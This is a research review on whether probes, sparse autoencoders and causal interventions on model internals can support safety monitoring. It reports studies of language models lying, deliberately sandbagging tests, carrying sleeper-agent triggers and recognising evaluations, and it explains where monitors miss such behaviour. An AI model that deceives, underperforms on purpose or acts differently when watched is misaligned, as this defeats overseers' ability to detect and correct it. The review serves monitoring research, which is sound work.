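# Can interpretability tools that fail to localise causal effects still support safety monitoring?

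## What do monitors of model internals read, and what does it mean to localise a cause?

Monitoring a language model's internals means reading the numbers it computes as it runs, in addition to the text it produces, to check for trouble such as a dangerous request from a user, a lie, or an action the operators would never have approved. The usual reason, given in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, is that a model might produce harmless-looking output while its internal reasoning is misaligned. The tools come from interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring among the field's goals. Interpretability researchers also intervene by changing the numbers during a run to see whether the output changes. Sometimes a signal predicts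 a behaviour very well, but the behaviour continues when researchers alter the signal.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish a model's internal state during a lie from its state during an honest answer. A probe trained on one family of models detected lies in two other families with an average score of 0.933, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nyoma then subtracted the deception direction from a model's internal state while it was lying, but the model did not switch to the truth in any of eight attempts. Eight attempts are very few, and the probe may partly have learned a role-play template that produced many of the lies. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), by contrast, describes a deception probe whose direction could be used to make models give dishonest answers more or less often. Anyone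 who finds a probe like Nyoma's still has to decide whether it is worth running as a safety monitor.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes an activation, a vector of numbers. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) uses the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 for deception experiments. This model has 62 layers, and each activation has 5,376 numbers.

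Most monitors read the residual stream, which *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) defines as the running vector sum that every layer reads and adds to. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can still be available many layers later.

Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain. Researchers instead look for directions. A direction is a pattern across all the numbers, written as a vector v of length 1, and the dot product v·h gives the position of an activation h along it. Subtracting that component leaves the part of h in the orthogonal complement, which in Gemma's case still has 5,375 dimensions. These can hold a second copy of the same information, which causes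 much of the trouble with interventions. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions. Two directions give a plane, and fifty give a fifty-dimensional space inside the full one.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe computes one number from an activation:

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant that shifts the score up or down. To train a deception probe, researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive runs and label them. Logistic regression, the most common method, turns the score into a probability and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The mass-mean probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) is simpler and sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. Once trained, either probe needs only one dot product per reading, so it appeals to people who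 want to check every reply.

The training doesn't test whether the model itself uses w. It can produce any direction that separates the two sets of examples, including one that tracks the style of the prompts.

A linear probe reads only one direction, a weighted combination of the directions it is trained on. Kumar trained probes on only the k directions along which activations vary most. On four sizes of Gemma, the probes scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with k = 1, at least 0.90 with k = 5, and above 0.99 with k = 50. Kumar takes this as evidence against a single deception direction, but the results support only the weaker claim that the useful direction isn't the one along which activations vary most.

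A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write the two steps as:

encode: z = f(h)

decode: ĥ = c + Dz

The encoder f produces z, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, the matching entry of z is how active that feature is, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give the feature a label such as "deception" or "bananas". A monitor can raise an alarm when a chosen feature becomes active, or feed many features into a classifier.

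SAE reconstructions are never exact. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 features on a Gemma model, and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals (1 would mean the same direction). A monitor that reads only the features misses any information the reconstruction leaves out. SAEs can also split one concept across several features, or use a specialised feature for some cases that a broader one would be expected to cover. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

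Since h is roughly a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity zᵢ, a probe's score is roughly a constant plus the sum of the features' contributions, each equal to zᵢ(w·dᵢ). Tiwari and colleagues use this to list the features that a probe relies on.

### Three ways to intervene

Ablation removes something. For a single direction v, the edit is:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Ablation removes an activation's component along a direction v, and the model continues its computation with the changed activation. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied ablation to Minerva-7B, a language model, on 25 prompts where the model gave a false answer while apparently suppressing the true one. Removing the direction tied to the false answer across a band of layers corrected 11 of the 25 answers, while removing a random direction corrected none. A positive result like this is decent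 evidence that the model relied on something along the tested direction in those runs.

If ablating the direction a probe reads doesn't change a model's behaviour, the model may still use the information the probe detects. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with an activation that stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe that reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a newly trained one can read y from the second copy just as accurately. If the later layers use the second copy, the behaviour doesn't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model never needed y. If they use the first copy, performance collapses even though the activation still contains y. Jiang also found in small sequence models that a probe refitted after ablation regained its original accuracy in every case tested.

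Removing one probe's direction can leave information that another linear probe could still read. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains another probe on what is left, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The removed directions form a subspace. Deleting it reduced the relative accuracy of two small pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of equal size reduced it by less than 0.03. Information in a nonlinear form could still remain.

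Patching replaces activations with those from another run. *The Point of No Return* (2026) patched activations from honest runs into selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, during deceptive runs. It looked for the smallest group of heads that halved the probability of a deceptive sentence. If the patch works, the replaced part carries a difference between the two runs that affects the output. If it fails, the difference may reach the output through other components, or an earlier layer may already have determined the answer. An advantage of patching is that the model itself produced the new values, though mixing two runs can still create a combination the model would never reach by itself.

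Steering adds a chosen direction:

h′ = h + a·v

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction in the model Qwen 3.5-2B that separates English from Chinese text and added it, with strength a, while the model was processing English prompts. At one layer and strength, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese. Such a result shows that adding the direction is enough to change the behaviour, but the change may happen through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a known case in which an edit activated a dormant pathway and changed the answer through it.

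When steering has no effect, the strength, the layer or the direction could be wrong. Testing the same tool on something else helps narrow down the cause. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), adjusting SAE features labelled as deception didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying about its role in a game, but adjusting a banana feature kept bananas out of the output. Since the method could control some of the model's output, the problem was more likely to be the labels or the features.

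All of these edits need a random-direction control, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model's output. Researchers repeat the edit with an equally large change in a random direction. In Srivastav's experiment, the random edit produced only 2.7% Chinese characters, so the effect came from the language direction and not from the size of the change.

These questions predate current safety monitors. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels, to help check whether the information it finds is really present in the model. A probe that learns random labels nearly as well as the real task has enough capacity to memorise, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Two years later Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether the model used the information. Their method, amnesic probing, erases a property by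 iterative nullspace projection and measures how the model's behaviour changes. As Tiwari and colleagues recount, that work found that how well a probe could read a property need not track how much the property mattered for the task. Since then, decodability, which is how well a property can be predicted from activations, has been treated as a separate question from use.

### Localised and distributed causes

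A component is sufficient for a behaviour if changing it is enough to cause the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour can't happen without it. Steering tests sufficiency, and ablation tests necessity, provided it erases the information. The two tests can give different answers. For example, a hospital with mains power and a backup generator can keep its lights on with either source, so each is sufficient but not necessary. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post, criticises the field's habit of "extract + steer = done", which leaves necessity untested.

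Causal localisation means finding a small part of the model that can be edited to change the behaviour across many inputs without affecting other abilities, so a single successful edit is not enough to show it.

Tan and colleagues studied sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the models sandbag. At a single layer, the researchers set the activation along one direction in the residual stream to its average value when the model answers honestly. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, and the median run recovered 96% of the lost accuracy. The choice of layer mattered because later layers restored the sandbagging signal if the edit came too early, and the answer was already determined if it came too late.

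They also built models with a fourth method, circuit breaking, which trains a band of layers to rewrite the activation. In these models, the single-layer edit failed at every layer. The researchers restored full performance only by inserting the stored traces of an unlocking password into the attention of every layer. The effect is distributed, meaning that researchers can act on its cause, but no small part of the model contains that cause.

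An effect can also be spread across features within one layer. Suppose twelve SAE features each push a model one unit towards a lie, and the model lies whenever the total is above six. Removing any one feature leaves a total of eleven, so the model still lies, and a search that tests features one by one would find none in the dictionary that matters. Removing the whole subspace that the twelve features span stops the lie. An effect that shows up when a whole subspace changes, but not when any one feature does, is below single-feature resolution.

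### How to score a monitor

An operator turns a score into a monitor by picking a threshold and deciding what happens above it, such as blocking the reply or alerting a person. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Most papers report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one.

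A high AUROC can hide a poor monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1% it caught 18.9%. (The researchers got these activations by replaying runs of Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the signal could not possibly have caused the behaviour it detected.)

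Even a small false positive rate matters because bad cases are rare. If 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, a monitor that catches half of them at a 1% false positive rate produces 50 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

A monitor's detection rate also depends on which harmless cases are used to set its threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on 139 lies in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The probe's AUROC was 0.936, yet it flagged none of the lies. The AUROC compared the lies with honest answers to the same sort of question, and the lies usually scored higher. But the threshold was set at the top 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and no lie scored that high.

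Even the 0.936 is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers scored 1,000 random directions on the same data, the middle 95% of scores extended up to 0.926. Nearly all the lies were denials of knowledge and most honest answers weren't, so a detector could score well by responding to the wording.

### Inputs, actions and intentions

Saying that a probe "detects deception" could mean any of three things. First, the probe might be detecting a property of the input, such as a request for help with a weapon or a prompt that tells the model to lie. A person can check whether the input has that property by reading it, and the detection can be correct whatever the model does next.

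A probe can instead predict a future action. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested probes on models the company had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, for example by writing vulnerable code. The probes were built from generic question-and-answer pairs, such as asking whether the model is doing something dangerous and answering yes or no. They predicted whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour with AUROC above 99%. Such predictions can be checked against what the model then does. However, these models were deliberately trained to misbehave, and the signal might be less clear in a model that learned to misbehave some other way.

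The hardest target to monitor is an internal state, such as a belief or an intention. Al Zami and colleagues count a statement as a lie when the model asserts something it believes to be false, and they take its belief to be what it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. By that definition, the text alone may not show whether a statement is a lie. In their data, 78 lies and 112 honest denials consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." A direction built to track whether the model knew the answer scored 0.793 on these statements, while the upper edge of the random range was 0.733. The signal is real but modest, and the lies and the honest denials were also responses to different questions.

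Researchers often train a probe on one target and report that it detects another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that common deception probes learn from the label "the instruction was deceptive", which describes the input. In 29 to 41% of the examples Kumar tested with this label, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite its instructions. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.998 on the successful lies and 0.999 on the examples answered correctly, so it was not detecting whether the model lied. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues that probes of this type detect deceptive intent. Kumar's results are consistent with that, but also with the probe merely recognising a kind of prompt.

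Interventions don't always show what a model intends, either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found that the persona in the prompt causally affected whether a model preferred to conceal information. But a persona told to maximise profit still concealed more even when concealment worked against profit, so it is hard to say what objective, if any, the model was pursuing.

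## How are causal effects spread beyond single features?

When researchers can't find a single feature that controls a behaviour, they can train a larger SAE, which might contain it. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, measured how much this helps. They compared seven SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The SAEs ranged from 16,384 features to 64 times as many. Across that range, the number of features that were active with any regularity grew 15.6 times, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number with a noticeable effect on the model's output grew only 4.35 times, from 328 to 1,427. A monitor could therefore read most of the extra features, but they had little effect on the output on their own.

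### Causal dimensionality

Sarkar and Deka's explanation is that only a limited number of directions in a layer affect the output, so as an SAE grows, there are gradually fewer new ones left to find. They call this number the layer's causal dimensionality, κ.

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If a researcher adds a small vector v to an activation, the logits change by approximately Jv. The matrix J, known as the Jacobian, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. When Jv = 0, a small step along v has almost no effect on the output for that input.

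To describe a layer in general, the definition averages over many inputs:

M = average of JᵀJ

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the average squared change in the logits for a small step along v, relative to the squared size of the step. The eigenvalues of M divide the total effect among perpendicular directions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of those directions, then:

κ = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

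If ten directions have equal shares of the effect, κ is 10. If one has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, κ is about 1.65. κ can't exceed the number of dimensions in the activation, which is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B.

Computing M exactly would take about 2,300 backward passes per input, so Sarkar and Deka estimated κ from the SAEs instead. They gave each feature an attribution score, which is its activity multiplied by how quickly the output changes with that activity. The score approximates the result of patching the feature without a separate run for each one. They averaged the scores over 200 text passages and counted a feature as causally active if its average reached a fixed cut-off, set so that the top 2% of features in the smallest SAE passed. The starting count of 328 follows from that choice of cut-off, so only the growth from there is a finding. The curve they fitted to the counts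 levelled off at about 1,990, or 86% of the layer's dimensions.

The method assumes that an SAE's feature directions eventually cover every direction that affects the output as the SAE gets wider, that the attribution scores rank the features correctly, and that every feature is active on some inputs. The scores agreed well with exact patching on a sample of 1,000 features, with a rank correlation of 0.838. The third assumption looks weaker, since about three quarters of the features in the largest SAE were active on no more than one token in 10,000. Even if all three assumptions hold, the count approaches κ only when the directions that affect the output have about equal effects.

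The value of 1,990 is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and the upper end is more than twice the largest value κ can take. The 4.35-fold growth is more reliable, but it depends on the cut-off. It failed a robustness test that Sarkar and Deka had committed to in advance, because the count grew 12.3-fold and 21.4-fold at two looser cut-offs. The slow growth also appeared only when they compared SAEs with the same average number of active features. In a series where that number drifted upwards, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that the number of features with strong individual effects grows slowly when sparsity is held fixed.

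A high κ on general text doesn't mean that the causes of a particular behaviour are widely spread. Sarkar and Deka also looked at 56 features that earlier work had tied to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. On prompts about agreement, 55 of the 56 ranked in the top 5% by attribution score, but on general text the same method recovered only 4% of them. Features that matter for deception could be just as hard to find in a survey of ordinary text.

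The count of causally active features fell from 328 to 171 before it recovered. Sarkar and Deka suggest that a wider SAE had split some features into parts, each with too small an effect to reach the cut-off. If the same thing happened at larger widths, part of the slow growth would come from this splitting rather than from running out of directions.

### One concept split over many features

This division is known as feature splitting. To measure it, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generated 382,884 sentences from a grammar, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and labelled each sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features tracked only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. When the researchers limited the number of features a probe could use, its gains from extra features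 began to tail off only once it had at least ten. Removing only one of those ten features would leave the other nine in place.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) explains that splitting happens because an SAE feature has only one direction, while some concepts need several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the names of the months form a ring in calendar order. Moving an activation around the ring changes which months the model predicts, so the ring affects the output.

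A ring needs a plane, and one direction can't cover a plane. Suppose a concept has d dimensions and an SAE can use at most k features at a time to represent it, with k smaller than d. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, when the activations vary enough within those dimensions, the number of features N must satisfy:

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

Here t is the length of the part of the activation that represents the concept, ε is the largest reconstruction error allowed, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. If only one feature is active at a time, the exponent is 1 for a concept that fills two dimensions, so halving the error doubles the minimum number of features. For a concept that fills four dimensions, the exponent is 3, so halving the error multiplies the minimum by eight.

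If the SAE can use d features at once, d features are enough to reconstruct the concept perfectly. Training can still favour splitting, because many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total activity of their features. For example, to reach a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular feature directions, the two features need an activity of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total. A new feature that points straight at it needs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a direction can lower the loss even when the existing features already cover the whole subspace. Their proof applies to SAEs with this penalty, not to those that enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of features active.

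Of 77 SAE features selected in Mistral-7B for responding to the names of months, the 12 that contributed most to the representation of the months supplied only 28% of the total activity. Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative autoencoder learns small subspaces instead of single directions, and one of these subspaces held the complete ring of months. In matched comparisons on GPT-2, their autoencoder predicted members of a concept family better from a few coordinates but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

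### Redundant carriers

A behaviour can also survive the removal of any one component because several components contribute to it independently. Suppose three features, directions or attention heads each add 1 to a total, and the model lies whenever the total is at least 1. When all three are active, the total is 3. Removing any one leaves 2, and removing any two leaves 1, so the model still lies. It stops only when all three are removed, so ablating them singly or in pairs would miss all of them.

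Patching suggests the opposite. In an honest run, all three carriers contribute 0. If a researcher copies any one carrier's value from the lying run into the honest one, the total rises to 1 and the model lies. Any one carrier is therefore enough to produce the lie, although no particular carrier is necessary.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, turns this mismatch into a theorem. In the theorem's simplified model, the carriers' contributions add up to a score and the sign of the score decides the output. Let aᵢ be the contribution of carrier i in the run that a researcher edits, and let bᵢ be its contribution in the run that supplies the patch. Then:

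patching carrier i changes the score by bᵢ − aᵢ

ablating carrier i changes the score by −aᵢ

Patching measures how much the carrier differs between the two runs, while ablation measures how much it contributes to one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

Patching and ablation can therefore give different results for the same carriers in the same run. Khemais's construction, written out for three carriers, adds a constant of 0.5 to a contribution of −0.5 from each carrier, for a score of −1. Each carrier contributes 1 in the other run, so patching any one of them adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the output. Ablating any one adds only 0.5, so the score becomes −0.5 and the output doesn't change. Ablating all three raises the score to 0.5 and flips the output.

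The theorem assumes that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged, which is often false in real models. Removing an attention head, for example, changes the input to the rest of its layer. Khemais tested the additive model on small transformers trained on an artificial task and found that it predicted the edited networks less well the more their components interacted (the rank correlation was −0.83 over 39 ablations). But the three-carrier example doesn't require any interaction, because a model can appear to repair itself after an ablation when the remaining carriers were already sufficient.

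If the three redundant carriers are always active together, a monitor that reads only one of them will catch every lie. But a total of 1 is enough for the model to lie, so the same monitor would miss a lie that came from one of the other carriers alone.

### Effects spread over layers

A causal effect can also be spread across layers. Khemais describes earlier work on the "Hydra effect", in which researchers removed an attention layer and later layers changed what they did, making up for part of the loss. In a more extreme case, Tan and colleagues built circuit-broken models on which no single-layer edit worked.

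Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be spread in a similar way. A model that can recognise tests could behave well only during them, which matters for safety. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 open models. Its mass-mean probes separated prompts that looked like tests from prompts that looked like ordinary use. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.86, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

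Steering at one layer had almost no effect, changing AUROC by at most 0.017 in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together lowered the model's own AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones by up to 0.123. It also moved the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, up when steering towards "evaluation" and down when steering towards "deployment". Random vectors had none of these effects.

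The experiment doesn't establish that the signal has to change at several layers at once. The single-layer and multi-layer results came from different models, so the Llama model might have responded to steering at one layer too. Three edits also add up to a larger total change than one. A fair test would vary only the number of layers and keep the model and total steering strength the same.

Nayan and colleagues also looked for the probe's direction in an SAE for Gemma-3-1B. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with it, and most of the features that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt corresponded to formatting. These results are consistent with a spread-out signal, but also with a probe that had partly learned the format of test questions.

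### Two searches that found no small cause

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, searched for a localised cause in a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles and isn't a language model. The network keeps two internal states, one high-level and one low-level, and updates them repeatedly before answering. Linear probes on the high-level state detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, but ablating the probes' directions did no more damage than ablating random ones. Ablating the whole high-level state at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, which shows that the state itself mattered.

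Rodrigues and Kang then trained SAEs on the states and removed 50 features at a time, either the most active or a random set. The table gives the change in performance for each, in percentage points.

| Task and measure | 50 most active removed | 50 random removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles), correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |
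| Sudoku, model trained by a different method | −29.64 | −29.63 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network's computation is distributed. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they ranked the features by activity rather than by effect on the answer. This ranking could miss a small group of important features that aren't the most active, and Rodrigues and Kang suggest trying a ranking by attribution.

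Reconstruction error could also explain the near-identical numbers. To remove features, the researchers replaced the network's state with the SAE's reconstruction of it, minus the chosen features, and compared the result with the untouched network. Reconstruction error therefore affects both columns equally. If it caused most of the loss in the last row, for example, the choice of features would hardly matter. Running the network on the full reconstruction, with no features removed, would separate the effect of this error from the effect of removing features.

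Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a behaviour that is easy to see in a model's answers. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 398 multiple-choice questions, both as written and with an added claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. With the claim added, the model chose the endorsed option on 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the claim.

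The researchers ran seven patching tests to find where the claim took effect. They copied activations from the run without the claim into the run with it and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the correct answer:

R = (patched margin − misled margin) / (clean margin − misled margin)

The margin is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the endorsed one, and R = 1 means that the patch undid the claim's whole effect on that margin. Each test compared the average R on questions where the model switched with the average on similar questions where it resisted. A scan over possible sites found a positive difference, but the difference was negative when the researchers patched the selected sites and when they tested new questions. No test established that patching undid more of the claim's effect on questions where the model switched.

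Li and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. When the model resists the claim, the clean and misled margins can be close together, so R divides by a small number. A patch that does very little can then look like a large restoration, which makes the resisted questions a poor baseline.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, acted as a monitor and sorted 22 balanced cases into switched and resisted without a mistake. It read the question, the written reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. The result shows that people can detect a behaviour without knowing where it comes from. However, the detection was close to trivial and used no activations, which leaves open whether a probe would have worked.

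### Cases where one direction or feature matters

Some causes are much easier to find. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates whether a language model refuses a request. Nayan and colleagues cite this as one of several results showing that researchers can often locate and control a signal that matters for behaviour. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that a single direction controlled sandbagging in most of the models they tested.

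Mueller and colleagues are more cautious, placing the refusal study among those that test one concept at a time, which leaves open whether a direction also changes other things. In their own experiments, steering a single SAE feature generally affected several concepts, even though the features acted on separate subspaces and had looked cleanly separated in tests of what they predicted. A direction can therefore control refusal powerfully without its causal effects being limited to refusal.

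Single SAE features can have causal effects too. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to one word and its variants. Deleting such a feature significantly lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. The effects were often small. For ordinary nouns, the average drop was 0.063, and only 13% of deletions changed the logit by more than 0.1. For numbers, the average drop was 0.522. Features for single words are also about the simplest case, so these results are weak evidence about concepts like deception.

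### What does a failed localisation prove?

A failed search shows that none of the edits the researchers tried had an effect large enough to detect. They need to rule out some simpler explanations before concluding that the cause is distributed.

Interpretability tools may fail to localise an effect because they were applied to the wrong layer. Researchers can check this by replacing a layer's whole activation with the one from another run. If the behaviour doesn't change, there is little reason to search that layer's features, although opposing effects within the layer can cancel out. Token position also matters. In the puzzle network's maze task, replacing the high-level state with one from another maze had little effect until the final step, when it cut the share of valid paths by 26 percentage points.

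If replacing the whole activation changes the model's output but replacing any single feature does not, the SAE's dictionary of features may be the problem. Cho and colleagues compared different families of SAE on the same model. Deleting the feature for a word did lasting damage to the model's prediction of that word with some families, but with LlamaScope the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98% of cases. Since the model was the same, the difference came from the SAEs, and Cho and colleagues suspect it was due to how the SAEs were trained. A researcher who had only LlamaScope could easily have concluded that the model stores words redundantly.

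An unsuitable intervention can also hide a cause. Ablation misses components that carry the same information redundantly, which patching would find, and steering may act at too few layers. Small samples make causes even harder to detect, because random edits also change some answers. In a separate experiment on spotting security flaws in code, Li and colleagues ablated a probe's direction and changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Ablating each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11. The probe's direction probably mattered (p = 0.051), but a slightly smaller experiment could have missed its effect.

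Good evidence for a distributed cause must therefore include an intervention that works. Changing a large set of features or layers should change the behaviour, while changing an equally large random set, or only small parts of the chosen set, should not change it in the same model. Tan and colleagues came closest to this with their circuit-broken models, but they built those models to behave that way. Nayan and colleagues found a joint edit that worked and random controls that didn't, but they did not test single layers in the same model. In the puzzle network, changing the random set did as much damage as changing the chosen one. Li and colleagues found no edit that worked specifically on the switched answers, so the cause could be distributed, or it could be local and they missed it.

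Checking every small set of features isn't practical either. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion sets of three, so even a thorough search will leave most combinations untested.

### Learned subspaces can overstate an effect

Researchers can train a subspace directly instead of testing combinations of features. The best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for a subspace where replacing only that part of the activation with its value from another run makes the model give that run's answer. This can reveal an effect that no single feature shows, but the effect can also be larger than the model normally produces.

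*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from the strange published finding that patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, patching the part learned by DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation.

For small changes, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole activation moves the output by 2 and patching one part moves it by 6, patching the rest must move it by −4. The part has a larger effect because patching it alone leaves out the rest, which would normally offset some of that effect, not because it isolates the cause better. DAS usually trains the subspace to make the other run's answer as likely as possible, so it tends to select parts with exaggerated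 effects like this.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole input. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, patching only the direction that DAS found moved the answer 3.0 times as far as swapping the entire review. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They then changed only the training goal, so that DAS aimed to match the effect of swapping the input instead of exceeding it. The learned effect fell close to the target across fourteen models, which indicates that most of the excess had come from the original training goal.

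In earlier layers, DAS also found effects where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that one learned subspace worked through a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed that interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz's account doesn't require a dormant pathway, but it also suggests caution about treating a large effect as a discovery about the model.

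If a learned subspace produces an effect that no single SAE feature does, the subspace may have captured a real cause that the SAE had split up, or training may have found an unusually effective way to push the model. The difference matters for claims that an effect is below single-feature resolution. Patching the whole activation at the same place gives a baseline that involves no training. When the learned subspace has a much larger effect than that baseline, researchers shouldn't count the excess as something the model does on its own.

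## How can a signal predict behaviour without driving it?

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The same can happen inside a language model. If an earlier state of the network causes both an activation pattern and a behaviour, a probe that reads the pattern will predict the behaviour, but changing the pattern won't affect the behaviour.

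### A common cause

Suppose a hidden state z is +1 when a model is about to lie and −1 when it is about to be honest, and each happens half the time. The network copies z into two coordinates of an activation, with separate noise in each copy:

a = z + noise

b = z + noise

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model lies whenever b is positive, and no later layer uses a.

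Each copy has the same sign as z with probability Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The signs of a and b agree when both copies match z or when both fail to:

0.977² + 0.023² ≈ 0.956

So the sign of a agrees with the output about 95.6% of the time, and a monitor that uses a as its score has an AUROC of about 0.975. But if a researcher sets a to +3 in every run, the model lies in exactly the same runs as before. Observing a and setting it give different probabilities:

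P(lie, given that a is observed to be positive) ≈ 0.956

P(lie, given that someone sets a to a positive value) = 0.5

A monitor only needs the first probability to be high, which depends on how accurately the earlier layers write z into a. Steering needs the second probability to differ from 0.5, which depends on whether the later layers read a. Raising the noise level from 0.5 to 1 would lower the agreement to about 73%, but a would be just as useless for steering.

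Now suppose a researcher trains a probe on both coordinates to predict z. The two copies are equally reliable, so the best linear probe weights them equally, even though only b affects behaviour. This probe is right 99.8% of the time. Steering along its direction would change behaviour, because doing so changes b. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that all the information a probe uses is causal.

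Changing a signal can also alter behaviour that the signal doesn't predict. Suppose the model's decision depends on b + c, where c is a third coordinate that is zero in every normal run. Adding 5 to c would make the model lie almost every time. But c never varies in normal runs, so it can't predict when the model will lie, and successful steering therefore doesn't guarantee a good monitor.

A signal can also be an effect of the behaviour it detects, as with the *AgentDecept* probe, which worked from transcripts that another model had already written. Such a signal can raise an alarm afterwards, but it can't warn anyone before the behaviour happens.

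All of these predictions depend on the signal staying linked to the behaviour. In the model above, if z stopped affecting a, then a would no longer help a monitor predict b, even if z still controlled b.

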